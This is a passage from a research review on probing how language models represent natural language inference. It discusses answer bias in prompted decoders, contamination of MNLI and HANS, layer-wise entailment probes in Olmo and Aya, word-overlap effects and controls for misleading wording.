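BERT's classifier head learns its weights from NLI labels. A prompted decoder has no such head. It uses its general output layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. If $h$ is the final vector at the end of the prompt, and $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the output weights for the two answers, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})\cdot h$$

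This boundary is still linear, but its weights come mostly from predicting words in all kinds of text. It also changes if the prompt asks for "true" or "false" instead.

A prompted model may therefore favour one answer whatever the sentences are. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from test pairs and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52%. To correct for this, they subtract each answer's average score over the test set before choosing the highest. They measure the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the removal:

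$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where $c$ is chance accuracy. For DeepSeek on MNLI, $R$ was 22% without the correction and 49% with it. On HANS, the same correction could show whether the fine-tuned models of Gao and colleagues score entailed pairs higher than non-entailed ones, as BERT did when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues moved its threshold.

A decoder has no CLS token. It also processes text from left to right, so when the premise comes first, its vectors contain no information about the hypothesis. Researchers therefore usually probe the last token of the prompt, which can draw on both sentences. This works less well for models that write out their reasoning, because they may not compute the answer until after the prompt.

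Researchers can avoid some of these differences by adding a classification head to the decoder. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI with a head that takes the last token's vector as input. The BERT probing experiments would need few changes for such a model.

Exposure to the test data is harder to avoid with large language models. BERT came out before HANS, and its pretraining data had no NLI labels. A recent model may have seen both MNLI and HANS online, and its developers may have used NLI examples to train it to follow instructions. A comparison like Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's requires a version of the model that has never learned the task, and for a recent model that version may not exist.

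Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that exposure to the test sentences during pretraining explains how well models cope with missing words on MNLI. They searched OLMo 2's pretraining data and found 21% of MNLI's premises, but only 1% to 4% of its longer hypotheses. Four open models were no more robust on pairs whose premise appeared in that data than on the rest.

They also tested eight models on new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With nouns removed, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes cues such as "not", all seven models tested kept a smaller share on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others.

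The models can evidently use MNLI's cues in sentences they have never seen. But they also correctly labeled 93% to 98% of the intact pairs that lacked those cues, so the cues aren't necessary when the sentence is complete. A model may use a shortcut when words are missing without relying on it for normal input. These cues are also words in the hypothesis, not the syntactic heuristics that HANS tests.

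There is little evidence on whether the models saw HANS itself during training. The checks in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* were mostly inconclusive, though they suggested that the models had not memorized the test sets outright. Researchers could generate new sentence pairs by putting different nouns and verbs into the HANS templates. A model could not have memorized those pairs, but it might still have learned the templates.

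### Entailment probes in Olmo and Aya

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of two prompted models to predict the three NLI labels from the vector of the prompt's last token. The models were Olmo 3 7B Instruct, trained almost entirely on English text, and Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter model trained on many languages. The data came from SICK and its translations into Spanish, Dutch and Japanese.

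The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each label's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it predicts that label with the share of that label's cases it finds. A model that always answers "neutral" would score about 0.25.

| Model and language | Prompted answers | Probe, last layer | Selectivity, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, English | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
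| Olmo, Spanish | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Olmo, Dutch | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Olmo, Japanese | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Aya, English | 0.66 | 0.88 | about 0.15 |
| Aya, Spanish | 0.77 | 0.86 | about 0.15 |
| Aya, Dutch | 0.58 | 0.86 | about 0.15 |
| Aya, Japanese | 0.62 | 0.85 | about 0.15 |

Delbari and Pilehvar likewise found that a probe of BERT did much better than the model's own answers. Here, however, the probe was trained on 4,439 labelled pairs, while the prompted model had to follow instructions and produce the right word. Ramos Fernandez notes that this could explain some of the gap.

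The control probe used to measure selectivity learned a random label for the first noun in each pair. In Olmo (32 layers) and Aya (36 layers), selectivity was negative in the early layers, became positive around layers 10 to 12, and levelled off in the middle and later layers. In BERT-large, by contrast, probe scores on MNLI rose mainly in the last five of 24 layers. The control probe still reached about 0.64 for English in Olmo's last layer, so the vector at the end of the prompt retains a lot of information about individual words.

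This control cannot rule out word overlap as the source of the probe's success. In the English data, the two sentences share on average 61% of their words in entailed pairs, 66% in contradictions and 36% in neutral pairs. A probe could find most of the neutral pairs by their low overlap, then use negation to separate contradictions from entailments. Ramos Fernandez acknowledges that the probes may exploit such patterns. Training a probe on pairs with overlap balanced across the three labels would test this.

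Entailment probes trained separately on different languages were most alike in the middle layers. The cosine similarities between their weights were about 0.7 to 0.8 among English, Spanish and Dutch, and about 0.6 for pairs involving Japanese. Because the datasets are translations of each other, the similarity may partly reflect shared meaning or overlap instead of entailment.

Some probes transferred poorly to another language, particularly in Aya, but did much better after only two passes through the new language's training data. Their weights hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 to the originals, possibly because the languages occupy different regions of the vector space, so a probe can have nearly the right direction but a boundary in the wrong place. The same could happen to a probe trained on MNLI and tested on HANS.

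### Word overlap across the layers

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that shared words affect the similarity of sentence vectors at every depth, although exact wording might be expected to matter less in later layers as the models build up meaning. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained specifically to produce sentence vectors.

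Each test has an anchor sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$ that shares many words with the anchor but means something else. "The doctor visited the lawyer" could be an anchor, with "The lawyer received a visit from the doctor" as the paraphrase and "The lawyer visited the doctor" as the distractor. A layer passes if the paraphrase is closer to the anchor than the distractor is to either:

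$$\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}$$

Later layers passed more often, but failures remained common on the harder of the two datasets. The models trained for sentence similarity were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but did much worse when it changed only a relation, such as who did what to whom. The subject-object swaps in HANS make the same kind of change.

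Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and then fell again near the output. Performance on most tests of meaning also stalled or fell in the middle layers, so the loss of information about wording there does not correspond to a gain in information about meaning.

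The study did not test NLI, and it measured distances over the whole vector. Two sentences can be close overall and still differ clearly along one direction, which is enough for a supervised probe. An unsupervised method such as CCS is more at risk because it tends to pick up prominent features.

### Controls for misleading wording

The study by Choo and colleagues uses controls that would suit an NLI probe, although it is not about NLI. Its probes predict whether answering a request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether the request would change something, such as a booking. Each property is yes-or-no, so random guessing gets all three right 12.5% of the time.

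Half of the 1,600 training requests came from scenarios written in eight versions, one for each combination, so the topic did not reveal the label. The researchers kept all eight versions in the same part of the data and reserved five subject areas for testing. They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already gives the number of cables.

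| Method | Ordinary requests, all three right | Misleading requests, all three right |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 60% |
| Words and word pairs | 83% | 39% |
| Sentence vectors from another model | 84% | 37% |

The 34-point fall suggests that the probe relies on surface wording more than its score on ordinary requests indicates. It still scored more than 20 points above both baselines. Probes of three other models scored between 58% and 62% on the same requests.

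Choo and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own answers only on ordinary requests, where Llama got all three properties right 68% of the time. So the results don't show whether misleading wording causes errors in the model's answers or only in the probe's predictions. An NLI study should collect both the model's answer and the probe's prediction for every premise-hypothesis pair.

In such a study, HANS could serve as the misleading set. Each training scenario would include entailed and non-entailed hypotheses made from the same words. For example, the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" would appear with both "The actor advised the lawyer" and "The lawyer advised the actor".

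The closest existing studies each leave out part of this comparison. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on SNLI and RTE in Llama-2-7b, but not on HANS. Ramos Fernandez trained supervised probes only on SICK. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* changed the strength of attention heads in Gemma 3 1B and measured the model's answers on HANS, but did not compare probes on HANS and MNLI.

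Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to start with because its weights are public and its errors on HANS after fine-tuning are known. Researchers could train a probe on MNLI and test it on HANS, both before and after fine-tuning the model.
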